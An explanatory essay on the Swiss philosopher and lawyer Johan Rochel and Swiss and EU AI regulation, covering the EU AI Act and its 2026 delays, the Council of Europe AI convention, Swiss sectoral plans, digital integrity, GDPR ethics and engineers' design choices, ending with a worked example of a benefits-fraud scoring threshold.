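# Johan Rochel on AI regulation in Switzerland and the European Union

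## Who is Johan Rochel, and what must Switzerland decide about AI?

Johan Rochel is a Swiss philosopher and lawyer who works on the law and ethics of innovation, including AI and robots. He studied philosophy and law at the University of Bern, then earned a doctorate in European and migration law at the University of Fribourg. His early work was mostly about migration. His doctoral thesis, which Weblaw's profile *Johan Rochel* dates to 2010–2014, challenged the normative foundations of the EU's immigration regime. In *CV Johan Rochel 2019*, Rochel (2018) reported that his migration project had run more than a hundred ethics workshops in three languages. He has since written a habilitation, the second thesis that qualifies scholars for a professorship at German-speaking universities. It is about TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property.

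He now works at three universities. The University of Zurich's page *Johan Rochel* lists him as a private lecturer, the title of someone who has the habilitation and teaches without holding a chair. Avis d'experts' page *Johan Robert Rochel*, which collects his media interviews up to November 2025, places him at the law faculty in Fribourg and at the College of Humanities of EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. He began teaching a course on the ethics and law of AI at EPFL in 2023, according to the school's interview *I want to give students a toolbox for identifying ethical issues* (2024). He also co-founded ethix, a "lab for innovation ethics", and wrote the book *Les robots parmi nous* ("The robots among us"). He sits on the review board of foraus, a foreign-policy think tank where he had been a researcher since 2009.

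The Swiss debate on AI focuses on the EU AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty. The Act is not Swiss law, because Switzerland is not in the EU, but many Swiss firms have to obey it. Switzerland has signed the treaty and plans to ratify it. The two texts differ a good deal in what they require and who must comply.

### The EU AI Act

The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Council of the EU describes it as the first comprehensive legislation on AI and says it fully harmonises the rules for selling and using AI systems across the member states. It is a horizontal law, meaning it covers AI in every sector, from banking to border control. As an EU regulation, it applies directly, without national parliaments having to turn it into national law.

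The Act's requirements depend on a system's purpose. The Act bans a few uses outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour or scraping face images from the internet to build recognition databases. Most of its requirements apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is standalone systems in sensitive fields. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, migration, asylum and border control among these fields, and Euronews (2025) gives the everyday examples of software that analyses CVs, marks school exams or assesses loan applications. The second group is AI built into products that already need a safety assessment under EU law, such as lifts or toys.

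Systems outside the high-risk class may still have transparency duties. For instance, chatbot users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes need a label. Most other software, such as spam filters, has almost no new duties. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules on documentation and copyright, and the most powerful ones face additional rules.

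The provider of a high-risk system, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the market under their own name, carries the main burden. The provider must run a risk-management process, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and formally check that the system meets the requirements (a conformity assessment) before selling it. The deployer, meaning the employer or public office that uses the system, has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs. In many cases, public bodies must also assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

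The Act "applies globally", as the law firm Cooley puts it, to those who place AI on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters. A company in Zurich that sells CV-screening software to an employer in Munich is a provider under the Act. It has the same duties as a competitor in Berlin and, for a high-risk system, must also appoint a representative in the EU. The Act also covers firms outside the EU whose systems produce output used inside it. A Geneva agency that uses AI to rank job applicants and sends the ranking to a client in Lyon would fall under the Act, even if the software never left Switzerland. The Act does not cover a Swiss firm that builds AI only for Swiss customers if nobody uses the output in the EU.

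EU lawmakers staggered the AI Act's start dates from the beginning and have now moved several of them. The European Commission proposed the new dates on 19 November 2025 in its "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital rules. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have started.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
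|---|---|---|
| First list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Bans on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | none (new) | 2 December 2026 |
| Watermarks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Standalone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
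| High-risk AI inside products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Danish Standards, in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, explains that the high-risk requirements were delayed because companies were supposed to have technical standards and guidelines before the requirements began, and the standards were not ready. Other amendments make small changes to the substance but keep the risk classes. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission's own AI supervisor. In December 2026, the EU has more bans than it started with, while the part of the Act that would cost Swiss exporters most is still at least a year away.

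### The AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, and Switzerland has belonged to it since 1963. Its framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law dates from 17 May 2024. Fifty-seven states worked on the text, according to the law firm Wenger Vieli in *Schweizer KI Regulierung nimmt Form an*, so at least 11 non-members took part. Federal Councillor Albert Rösti signed it for Switzerland in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025.

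The convention obliges states to make sure that AI, from design to retirement, stays consistent with human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law. It sets out principles of human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. It has no list of high-risk products, conformity assessment or scale of fines, but it does require some specific measures. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to contest a decision and have somewhere to complain. States must have a procedure for assessing risks and impacts, and a body that oversees compliance. The preamble, as published in the EU's Official Journal (Council of Europe, 2026), also mentions wider concerns such as health, the environment and employment.

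The convention places obligations primarily on the state. It covers public authorities and private actors working on their behalf. A state must also address the risks from all other private actors, but it can either apply the convention's own obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". It has to declare its choice when it joins. This clause gives states a great deal of discretion, and much of the Swiss argument about implementation is over how to use it.

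Ratification alone would not change much for a Swiss hospital or bank. Treaties become part of Swiss law as soon as they bind the country, but a court can apply a treaty clause directly only if it is precise enough to decide a case. Most of the convention's clauses require each state to adopt or maintain measures, which Switzerland would still have to write.

### The options of 2025

The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, ordered an overview of possible approaches to regulating AI on 22 November 2023. It received the *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025) from the Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM) on 12 February 2025. All the options started from the finding, published in BAKOM's accompanying legal analysis, that existing Swiss law already applies to AI in full. A landlord who uses an algorithm to reject tenants is still subject to data protection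 law, and a cantonal office that uses software to decide on benefits is still bound by the constitution's ban on discrimination.

If Switzerland *continued as before*, it would leave the convention unratified and go on amending laws field by field where a problem appeared. Public bodies and firms would keep their existing duties, some of which are already specific to machines. Under the data protection act, for example, anyone who makes a purely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects must in principle tell the person concerned, who can ask for a human to review it.

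The overview distinguished a minimal and an extended way for Switzerland to implement the convention if it ratified it, which differ mainly in how they treat the private sector. A minimal version would require federal, cantonal and communal authorities to tell people when AI plays a part in a decision, assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, and provide a way to challenge the result. It would apply to firms where they act for the state, or where fundamental rights already have some effect between private parties, as with equal pay for women and men. An extended version would place comparable duties on the private sector generally, including insurers and recruitment agencies. BAKOM's analysis concluded that either version would require changes to Swiss law.

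If Switzerland ratified the convention and also aligned with the EU AI Act, it would adopt product rules close to the EU's on top of the convention's duties for the state. Providers would need risk management, documentation and conformity assessments for high-risk systems even if they sold only in Switzerland, and public bodies would take on a deployer's duties. The country would also need authorities to supervise the market and bodies to certify products. BAKOM expected this to need comprehensive legislation. The extra burden would be greater for firms with only Swiss customers, because a firm that already exports high-risk AI to Germany has to meet the EU's rules anyway.

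The Federal Council took the middle course that same day. Switzerland would ratify the convention and make the necessary legal changes sector by sector wherever possible. Under this sectoral approach, it would amend the laws on medical products, transport or banking instead of passing one AI law. The government accepted rules across all sectors only in central areas that concern fundamental rights. *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* (2026), from the Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH), gives data protection as an example. It adds that the convention, as the government means to adopt it, primarily covers state actors. That sounds closer to the minimal version than the extended one, but it leaves open which firms the law will reach. Non-binding measures, such as industry codes, would supplement the law. The business federation economiesuisse welcomed the decision within hours.

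### The agreement on product tests

Switzerland's decision not to copy the AI Act affects trade through its mutual recognition agreement with the EU, which was signed in 1999 and was not originally about AI. The agreement covers about twenty product sectors, including machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. Where the two sides accept that their rules for a product are equivalent, a manufacturer needs only one conformity assessment, by a recognised body on either side, to sell in both markets. Without recognition, a Swiss manufacturer must meet the EU's rules as any exporter from a third country does, with an EU certificate where the law requires one and a representative in the EU.

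Recognition under the agreement depends on Swiss and EU rules being equivalent, and the AI Act adds requirements to products that the agreement already covers. If a lift contains a high-risk AI component and Swiss law has nothing that matches the Act, a Swiss assessment is valid for the cables and brakes but not for the AI. Aligning Swiss law would not be enough, because the EU also has to agree to update the agreement. In May 2021, Swiss makers of medical devices lost their easy access to the EU market overnight. Switzerland had adapted its law to the EU's new rules on devices, but the EU declined to update the relevant chapter while the wider relationship was in dispute. The package of treaties that Swiss and EU negotiators concluded in December 2024 is meant to prevent a repeat by having the agreement updated regularly.

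The problem probably affects fewer AI systems than it first appears to. The AI Act lets providers of most standalone high-risk systems, including CV-screening software, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. This leaves no Swiss certificate for the EU to refuse, although the exporter still has to meet the requirements and appoint the representative. Recognition matters most for AI inside products that need an outside test. The rules for AI in products now start in August 2028, which gives Switzerland one year more than the original date for products and two years more than the original date for standalone systems.

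### The draft law

The February 2025 decision gave the Federal Department of Justice and Police until the end of 2026 to prepare a draft for consultation, working with the departments for communications and for foreign affairs. Consultation is a formal stage of Swiss lawmaking in which cantons, parties, associations and anyone else can comment before a bill goes to Parliament. In its preparatory papers for a working day on 27 October 2025, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), the Bundesamt für Justiz invited participants to discuss the convention's implementation by theme. A year later, the government had produced an interim report but no bill.

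On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council took note of the state of the work on AI regulation. Swiss IT Magazine reported in *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* that the consultation on the binding rules is now due to open in spring 2027, some months later than the government had planned. The outline has not changed since 2025. General rules will be limited to areas that touch fundamental rights, and the magazine names data protection, transparency and non-discrimination. Everything else will go into sectoral laws as far as possible. The government also published guidance for voluntary codes and a survey of what each federal office is doing or planning in its field.

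After the consultation, the Federal Council must still send a bill to Parliament. If Parliament passes it, opponents can force a popular vote by collecting 50,000 signatures. New Swiss rules therefore look unlikely before 2028, and the EU's rules for standalone high-risk systems may well apply to Swiss exporters first. The draft will have to specify which private firms the convention's duties should cover, what an authority must disclose when it uses AI, and who checks compliance, all of which the 2025 decision left vague.

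## What has Rochel said about how Switzerland should govern AI and robots?

Rochel does not appear to have said publicly whether Switzerland should adopt the EU AI Act or whether he supports the sectoral approach. Avis d'experts lists an interview with him from 26 November 2025, nine months after the government chose that approach, but its title gives only his name and field. His closest comment on the AI convention seems to be a remark about the committee that prepared it, in a text on a new fundamental right. He has said much more about who should be responsible for machines and how lawmakers should approach a new technology.

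### Who answers for a robot

Rochel's public comments on the subject began with robots. On 6 January 2020 he took part in a broadcast on their place in society, according to Avis d'experts. The other guest was Xavier Oberson, a Geneva tax lawyer who had written about taxing robots. On 30 June 2022 EPFL Press published Rochel's *Les robots parmi nous*, a 160-page book about the ethical questions that robots raise in industry, care, war and love. On 28 September 2022 he and Sylvain Métille of the University of Lausanne discussed on air who is responsible for everyday robots.

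In *L'éthique de la robotique*, a factsheet he wrote for the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW) in May 2022, Rochel argues that a robot can cause harm but can't be responsible for it, so a human always must be. The designer may have made a bad choice about what the robot can do, the manufacturer may have built it badly, or the user may have misused it. His argument depends on two meanings of "autonomous". Engineers call a robot autonomous if it can carry out its task from its own sensor readings, without human intervention, like a hospital robot that finds its own way around a trolley while delivering medicines. Philosophers also ask whether a robot can set and revise its own goals, which the hospital robot can't do.

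Rochel acknowledges that responsibility is harder to assign when robots learn from experience, because it is difficult to reconstruct how they came to behave as they do. He still thinks the usual categories of responsibility are enough, so long as the designers' choices predetermine the robot's decisions. His conclusion depends heavily on that condition. After two years in a care home, a learning robot might injure a resident by doing something that no designer chose and no user ordered. Rochel's argument rules out blaming the robot, but it leaves unclear whom the resident could sue.

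The law can deal with this without treating robots as persons. Swiss law already makes the keeper of a car pay for injuries the car causes, even without proof that the keeper was at fault, and legislators could do the same for robots. The EU's 2024 product liability directive instead treats software, including AI, as a product. Both approaches are compatible with what Rochel wrote, and he didn't choose between them in the factsheet.

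He also wrote there that people seem to need clear information about who is taking part in an interaction, for instance when they talk to a chatbot. The EU AI Act now requires something very similar, but he was making a point about manipulation, not commenting on the Act, which was still a proposal at the time.

### Places without machines

On 8 July 2022 Rochel gave an interview titled "Robots cannot replace human contact". According to the Italian summary by Avis d'experts, he said that machines should be banned from some places in favour of human contact, though this is the site's wording. He was more cautious in the SATW factsheet two months earlier, where he said that society needs to discuss which areas should not be robotised, so as to identify the situations in life where contact with another person must be preserved. He did not list any such areas.

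The factsheet also proposes two measures for the labour market. People need to adapt how they train throughout their working lives, and social policy should soften the impact when technology changes an industry quickly. Rochel wants governments to treat such change as permanent rather than wait until a catastrophe is under way to step in.

A rule that protects human contact would be quite different from most AI regulation. The EU AI Act requires systems to be safe, documented and supervised. A care robot could meet all of these requirements and still leave a resident without a conversation for a week. If Switzerland wanted to prevent that, the obvious place to do it would be the rules on care homes, which are largely a matter for the cantons. On this point, Rochel's view would fit the sectoral approach well, although he hasn't drawn that conclusion himself.

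### Technology as a political choice

After the release of ChatGPT, Rochel applied similar ideas to AI that has no body. In *Ethische Herausforderungen von ChatGPT*, a talk in Zurich on 5 April 2023, he advised his audience to look for the humans behind an AI system and to ask about their responsibility and economic interests. He also recommended deciding politically whether to allow the behaviour that a technology makes possible. On this view, whether employers may monitor every keystroke is a political decision, even though they now have the technology to do it.

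He gave a French version of the talk in Fribourg six days later, with a worked example from schools. In *Les défis éthiques de ChatGPT* (2023), he began with the purposes of homework, such as practising grammar or learning to build an argument. The next step is to decide which of these skills pupils should learn without technical help. Schools already make this choice with calculators, which they keep out of lessons on multiplication tables and allow in later mathematics. Rochel then asked who should decide: the teacher, the school, the cantonal authorities or the people who write the curriculum.

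Rochel gave the same answer on responsibility as he had for robots. A student who hands in a text written with ChatGPT is solely responsible for its content and must be able to explain how they produced it. He listed public institutions' dependence on private companies among the longer-term risks. Holding students responsible for their texts would do little to reduce that dependence, since a canton's schools, hospitals and tax office may all buy from the same supplier.

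Two months later, *L'IA* (Becker, 2023), an article in the Fribourg newspaper *La Liberté*, quoted Rochel as saying that "we must demand accounts" from elected officials and the companies that design these tools. The article also describes Swiss AI regulation as too vague, but that is Becker's judgment, not Rochel's.

### A right to digital integrity

Rochel's most specific proposal for Swiss law concerns the constitution. In *Connecting the Dots* (*Human Rights Law Review*, 2021), he argued that "digital integrity" should be a human right. Article 10 of the Swiss constitution already protects physical and mental integrity. Campaigners were preparing a popular initiative to add digital integrity to the article, which would have needed 100,000 signatures. The canton of Valais was considering a similar clause for its new constitution. Rochel also offered a less demanding version, in which digital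 integrity would only guide how existing rights are interpreted.

He explained what the right would cover in a short text for the LexTech Institute. It has three parts:

- People should be able to use digital technologies, which requires access and skills. This includes access to platforms that they need for their work or for political discussion.
- When they use them, they should be protected from surveillance, stalking and other harm, and keep control of their digital identity.
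- They should also be protected when they are only the object of a technology, as when a camera in a "smart city" tracks someone walking past.

Rochel wants to protect a person's capacity to act freely when technology is everywhere. He understands freedom as the philosopher Philip Pettit does, in the republican sense of not being subject to another's arbitrary power. He isn't claiming that everyone has a digital self that can be hurt as a body can. The new right would connect dignity, freedom and privacy, which courts might otherwise treat separately. Suppose the police install face recognition in a railway station. A court might consider only whether they store the images lawfully. Under Rochel's proposal, it would also have to decide what it means to move about freely while a machine can identify you.

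In this text, Rochel reports that the Council of Europe's ad hoc committee on AI, which did the groundwork for the AI convention, discussed a right to digital integrity as part of the new legal framework. The finished convention does not include this right, and its closest provision is an article on human dignity and individual autonomy.

The right to digital integrity has had more success in the cantons. Valais voters rejected their draft constitution in 2024, but Geneva has had the right in its constitution since 2023 and Neuchâtel since 2024, according to LexTech Institute's *L'intégrité numérique*, which adds that no federal law on the subject is on the agenda. A parliamentary report from the Canton of Neuchâtel quotes Rochel's definition of digital integrity as a "functional extension" of physical and mental integrity. It also warns that the cantons define the term differently, which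 could cause problems when they apply it. Rochel accepts that the right would not resolve every dispute about freedom and technology, but he thinks it would give those disputes a structure, which leaves judges much to decide.

### The warning against technological exceptionalism

Rochel wants a digital right, but he also warns against special law for new technologies. In *Learning from the Ethics of AI*, an article in the *Tilburg Law Review*, Rochel (2022) says that regulation should address the "socio-technical changes" that AI makes possible, not AI as such. These are changes in what people and institutions do with a technology, rather than in the technology alone. He calls the opposite attitude the trap of exceptionalism. Lawyers who fall into it overreact to whatever is new, stay within one domain, and develop new solutions to problems already solved each time an innovation appears.

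The worry is an old one in technology law. Rochel cites the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who in 1996 compared the new subject of internet law to a "law of the horse". Many court cases involve people selling horses, being kicked by them or betting on them. Easterbrook thought lawyers should learn the principles behind those cases by studying contracts and torts, and that the same was true of cases involving computers.

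Rochel's article is mainly about how to classify ethical guidelines on AI, and the warning takes up one paragraph among the definitions. He says there that he isn't making a normative argument for new international norms specific to AI, and he doesn't argue against them either. He calls his approach broadly descriptive, but admits that describing the law also helps to shape it. Anything the warning implies for a Swiss statute is therefore an inference.

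At first it seems to favour the sectoral approach. For example, employers could always discriminate, but a single program that ranks job applicants can now apply the same bias to thousands of applications at dozens of firms, and the people it rejects may never find out why. A legislator who started from those changes might strengthen anti-discrimination law and give applicants a right to an explanation, and neither rule would need to mention AI.

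But neither rule would be sectoral, because both would apply to banks, hospitals and restaurants alike, as data protection law already does. Rochel's warning is mostly about whether a rule covers only AI or any technology, which is a separate matter from whether it covers one sector or all of them. It counts equally against an AI law that repeats general law and against ten sectoral laws that each add a chapter on AI. One of the faults he lists is staying within one domain, which is a danger when federal offices separately revise the rules on transport, banking and medical products.

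The warning doesn't rule out something like the EU AI Act either. Most of the Act's duties depend on a system's purpose, so if a spam filter and a CV screener ran on the same model, only the CV screener would be high-risk. This is fairly close to regulating the changes that AI makes possible. The Act's rules on general-purpose models are harder to reconcile with Rochel's position, because they apply to a model before anyone has chosen a use for it. A defender of these rules could reply that the dependence of thousands of products on a few models that the products' buyers can't inspect is itself a socio-technical change.

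So the warning is compatible with a horizontal law if that law covers effects that existing rules miss. Digital integrity supports this reading because it would apply to every sector and every digital technology, and Rochel presents it as an extension of rights people already have.

### The Swiss argument over one AI law

The business federation economiesuisse wants as little new law as possible. In *KI in der Schweiz* (2025), it says that any necessary changes to existing laws should be selective and flexible, and that hasty or excessive rules could stifle AI's opportunities. It argues that if Switzerland doesn't let people use AI's potential, other countries will. In *Bonne nouvelle du Conseil fédéral*, it finds inspiring ideas in the EU AI Act but rejects a "copy-paste", preferring a Swiss approach that stays compatible with the country's main trading partners, especially the EU.

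The best evidence for this position is the Act's history. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. In 2026, they postponed the high-risk duties. If Switzerland had copied the Act in early 2025, it would have spent the following year revising its law. Manuel Kugler, who runs the data and AI programme at the engineering academy SATW, argues more generally in its *Regulation meets innovation* that AI develops so quickly that regulation itself becomes a risk.

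This is a good argument for waiting, but a weaker one for never having a general law. The EU delayed its high-risk duties but kept them. Once they apply, a Zurich company that sells CV-screening software to an employer in Munich will have to build in the Act's safeguards. It could still sell a version without them to an employer in Basel, unless Swiss law also required them. Swiss applicants would then have less protection than German ones against software made in Switzerland. This seems to me the strongest reason for closer alignment, and it holds whether or not the Act is good for exporters.

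Others want more protection, but not necessarily the EU's rules. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group, told SWI swissinfo.ch that the government's strategy was a step in the right direction but "timid and not very far-sighted". It wants faster action on people's rights, sustainability and the growing dominance of a few companies. Sector-by-sector changes are poorly suited to addressing that dominance, because the same companies supply every sector. In the same article, the industry association digitalswitzerland praised the strategy for its emphasis on self-regulation and minimal bureaucracy.

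Yaniv Benhamou, a Geneva law professor and member of a group working on the Swiss changes, takes a position in between. He expects changes in fields such as health, education and finance. But in the newspaper article *La surrégulation européenne agace les entrepreneurs*, he says Switzerland will probably also have to strengthen its anti-discrimination law because of the high risk of bias in recruitment. Although prompted by AI, that change would apply more generally, which is consistent with Rochel's warning against exceptionalism.

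Rochel's statements don't put him clearly in either camp. Like economiesuisse, he is reluctant to write laws for a technology as such. But he has told the public to demand accountability from companies and to ask about their economic interests, so he is unlikely to be satisfied with self-regulation alone. This is an inference from his 2023 remarks, which were not about the government's plan.

The same disagreements came up when the Federal Office of Justice invited participants to discuss the AI convention on 27 October 2025. Its report records one tension between compatibility with international rules, above all the EU's, and an independent "Swiss solution" that relies more on principles and self-regulation, and another between uniform minimum standards and flexible solutions. These are separate questions, since Switzerland could set its own minimum standards for every sector without copying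 the EU, or adopt the EU's rules for medical devices and leave other fields alone. Participants agreed more readily that the federal government, cantons and communes should be involved, together with business, researchers and civil society.

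## What does Rochel think ethics can do that law cannot do alone?

Laws on data and AI often use words such as "fair", "appropriate" and "acceptable", and a firm has to decide what they mean before it can comply. Rochel thinks ethical reasoning can help with those decisions. He explains how in two academic papers, one on the EU's data protection law and one on the engineers who build AI systems.

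### Where ethics enters data law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. In *Ethics in the GDPR*, Rochel (2021) complains that calling ethics a critical resource for data law has become almost a slogan, because it is often unclear what ethics is supposed to do there. He argues that ethics can help with two types of legal norm.

The first type is the GDPR's principles. They require organisations, for example, to process data fairly and to keep no more of it than they need. The principles are binding, and breaches can lead to the regulation's highest fines, but the GDPR states them only briefly. Hijmans and Raab (2021) also find in *Ethical Dimensions of the GDPR, AI Regulation, and Beyond* that the GDPR rests partly on principles and calls for ethical judgements. Rochel proposes to interpret the principles by "reflective equilibrium",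 a method from the philosopher John Rawls. You start with confident judgements about particular cases, look for a principle that explains them, and test it on further cases. When the principle and a judgement conflict, you revise whichever you have less reason to keep.

The duty of fairness shows how this might work, though the following example is not Rochel's. An online shop can tell from its sales records which customers run out of money before payday. It wants to show them adverts for expensive credit in the last week of the month. Its privacy notice mentions personalised advertising, and the customers have agreed to it.

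The shop's data protection officer might begin with two easy cases. It is fair to recommend a sleeping bag to someone who has just bought a tent, but unfair to use funeral purchases to find grieving people and sell them loans. The officer first tries the principle that a use of data is fair if the firm has told the customer about it. This fails because the same privacy notice would cover both cases. The officer then tries the principle that a firm must not act on a weakness it discovers in the data. This rules out targeting the grieving customers, but it would also stop a bank that notices a gambling problem from offering to block payments to casinos. So the officer narrows the principle to forbid only using a weakness against the person's own interests, which allows the bank's offer and still rules out the loan adverts.

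The officer still has to check the result against the GDPR's wording and the case law. Someone who starts from other cases, perhaps because they care more about letting adults take whatever loans they like, may reach a different principle. The method at least makes both of them state a principle that others can criticize. It also shows why consent doesn't settle the matter. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes procedural from substantive conceptions of fairness, and the shop's consent box deals only with procedure.

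Rochel calls the second type "evaluative judgment norms". The best-known ones come from the GDPR's approach to risk, which requires organisations to "calibrate the legal norms" to the risks for people's rights and freedoms (*Enhancing Compliance under the General Data Protection Regulation*, 2018). A hospital and a bakery both have to protect personal data, but the hospital needs much stronger measures and has to work out for itself how strong they should be.

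Rochel advises organisations that control data to use ethics here in three ways: to identify and assess risks, to improve their own processes, and to provide a basis for the codes of conduct that the GDPR provides for. If the online shop looked only for possible data leaks, it would miss the customer who ends up in debt. To improve its process, it could have someone outside the marketing department review each new use of customer data. A code for all online retailers could rule out targeting people in financial trouble, so that a careful shop wouldn't lose sales to a less careful one. Finding the risks is hard enough that Kloza, D’hulst and Aouadi (2025), in *What could possibly go wrong?*, were still working on how to do it seven years after the GDPR took effect.

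### Ethics before and after the law

The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a different division in 2018. "Hard" ethics shapes or challenges the law. His example is Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger although the law required it. "Soft" ethics is about what people should do beyond complying with the law. Floridi thinks soft ethics is suitable only where the law is already good, as he believes it is in the EU. He also thinks it helps companies spot socially acceptable opportunities and avoid actions that the public would reject even if they were legal.

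Under Floridi's scheme, the shop could comply with the GDPR first and then drop the credit adverts out of good corporate citizenship. Rochel places the ethical question earlier, because the shop doesn't know whether it complies until it has decided what "fairly" means, and if it gets this wrong, it may have broken the law.

Floridi also uses soft ethics for interpretation, which brings his account closer to Rochel's. The GDPR has 99 articles and 173 recitals, which are non-binding explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the articles. Floridi says soft ethics helps to interpret the recitals. This is hard to reconcile with his definition of soft ethics, since an ethical view that changes how a court reads an article also changes what counts as compliance. Rochel avoids the problem by connecting ethics directly to the binding principles.

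Hard ethics includes making new law, which Rochel has tried himself. He mentions in *L'intégrité numérique dans la Constitution* that he was an elected member of the assembly that drafted the Valais constitution. He sat on the assembly's committee for fundamental rights, which proposed the right to digital integrity by a very large majority.

### The objection to "ethification"

Some scholars think the EU turns to ethics too readily. In *The “Ethification” of Privacy and Data Protection Law in the European Union*, van Dijk and Casiraghi (2020) used "ethification" to mean the spread of ethics committees, advisory groups and guidelines in EU policy on data and AI. They warned that it could weaken people's existing legal safeguards.

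They complain that official ethics often adds little to the law. They examined a 2018 guidance note for EU-funded research, which said that a legal project is not necessarily ethical. But for risky projects, the note prescribed a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR already requires, and its criteria for when to do one were purely legal. An ethics reviewer trained in philosophy might then have to judge a legal document without the necessary skills, and the project would get a weaker check instead of a proper legal one.

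They also question the argument that law can't keep up with technology but ethics can. Ethical ideas may also need revising when technology changes how people live. Ethics is faster partly because it skips the legislative and court procedures that give law its democratic legitimacy. When Google publishes principles for AI, it is unclear who helped write them, who checks that the company follows them, and who answers for a breach.

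Rochel's GDPR paper, published eight months later, answers the complaint about content reasonably well. It gives ethics a specific task, such as deciding what "fairly" requires or which risks matter, so ethics doesn't have to repeat the law in a second list of principles. The law stays in force, since a regulator or court can overrule the shop's reading. *Making sense of data ethics* likewise treats data ethics initiatives as a complement to the GDPR.

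Ethics does much less to settle who decides. The shop's officer could complete the exercise without speaking to any customer who is short of money, and the shop must consult the regulator only if it finds, in its own assessment, that a high risk remains. Codes of conduct are better in this respect because a data protection authority must approve them. Rochel's approach may even add a danger. If ethical reasoning is part of interpreting the law, a company can present a convenient reading of "fair" as a considered ethical judgment. Someone outside the company must then be able to see and reject that reasoning, which requires legal procedure.

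Van Dijk and Casiraghi also reported a fear that companies would use ethics to delay or avoid binding rules on AI. The EU has since passed the AI Act, so ethics did not replace legislation there. In *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, Burri describes "fuzzy ethics" as passing into domestic law through the EU's regulation.

### The choices engineers make

Rochel and Evéquoz (2020), in *Getting into the engine room*, look for ethics in work that most people consider purely technical. In their view, an ethical question arises wherever someone has to choose between options and others could ask for the reasons. They say ethics is already present in how engineers configure an AI system, so they are not adding it from outside. They divide the configuration work into three phases, which engineers usually go through several times.

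In the first phase, the engineer selects and prepares the data. This involves choosing categories, which have disputed boundaries. People mostly agree on who is a human being, for example, but not about the very beginning or end of life. The engineer also has to deal with missing values, perhaps by averaging the neighbouring ones or by dropping a category with too many gaps. Merging two databases that contain the same name may turn two people into one. Rochel and Evéquoz argue that selecting nothing and letting the algorithm find what matters in all the data is also a choice, and that the engineer owes people a justification for it.

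An engineer can't call data biased without a benchmark. Men and women have different accident records, for example, and a car insurer could use that difference to set prices. EU law has barred insurers from pricing by sex since December 2012, so in this case the law supplies the benchmark. Where the law doesn't supply one, the engineer or the company has to choose it.

The second phase is the choice of algorithm. The fastest algorithm may not use the least energy, so engineers who say they pick the most efficient one still have to decide which kind of efficiency matters. A complex model may also predict better than a simple one but be much harder to explain. In the third phase, the engineer fine-tunes the algorithm, its settings or the data until the results are good enough, and under time pressure can easily mistake noise for a pattern. The engineer then has to tell the project leader what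 the system does badly.

Rochel and Evéquoz use non-domination, the freedom from arbitrary power that also underlies Rochel's right to digital integrity, to explain why engineers owe anyone a justification. Pettit calls power arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to take your interests into account. A tenant whose landlord can evict her whenever he likes is not free in this sense, even if he never does it. Engineers can have this kind of power over the people their system will assess, most of whom they will never meet, and over a project leader who doesn't understand their work. Their employers may also dominate them by making them work on projects they can't endorse. Doctors are in a similar position, since they have power over patients but a hospital may have arbitrary power over them.

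Engineers are therefore responsible for more than their mistakes. They should be accountable, that is, able to justify their choices in terms that other members of the community can understand. They should also have character traits such as rigour and attention to others. In practice, the paper asks them to document how they corrected the data, say what they mean by efficiency, and set aside time to discuss the system's limits with the project leader. According to the paper, their responsibility increases with what they know about how the client will use the system, and they should also find out the project's objectives and the reasons behind them. Without this second requirement, engineers could limit their responsibility by not asking.

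I doubt that a duty to justify is enough to prevent domination. A project leader who wants a cheap system may accept poor reasons, and the people the system assesses aren't part of the discussion. Besides professional codes, Rochel and Evéquoz do mention constitutional guarantees and democratic contestation, and the people assessed would need these public remedies.

### Moving a threshold

The paper points out that a spam filter should let some spam through rather than hide genuine emails. Both kinds of error harm the same person in that case, whereas errors in public services often harm different people.

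Suppose a Lausanne firm sells a program that scores benefit claims from 0 to 100 for signs of fraud. The benefits office freezes payments for a month on every claim that scores above a threshold while its staff investigate. Of 1,000 claims (the figures are invented), 100 are fraudulent and 900 are honest. Among the honest claimants, 300 have irregular incomes, which tend to raise the program's scores.

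| | Threshold 70 | Threshold 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims caught (of 100) | 60 | 85 |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 40 | 15 |
| Honest claims frozen (of 900) | 45 | 180 |
| – irregular income (of 300) | 30 | 120 |
| – regular income (of 600) | 15 | 60 |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 catches 25 more fraudulent claims but freezes 135 more honest ones. Total errors rise from 85 to 195. Errors that harm honest claimants rise from 45 to 180, while those that cost the public money fall from 40 to 15.

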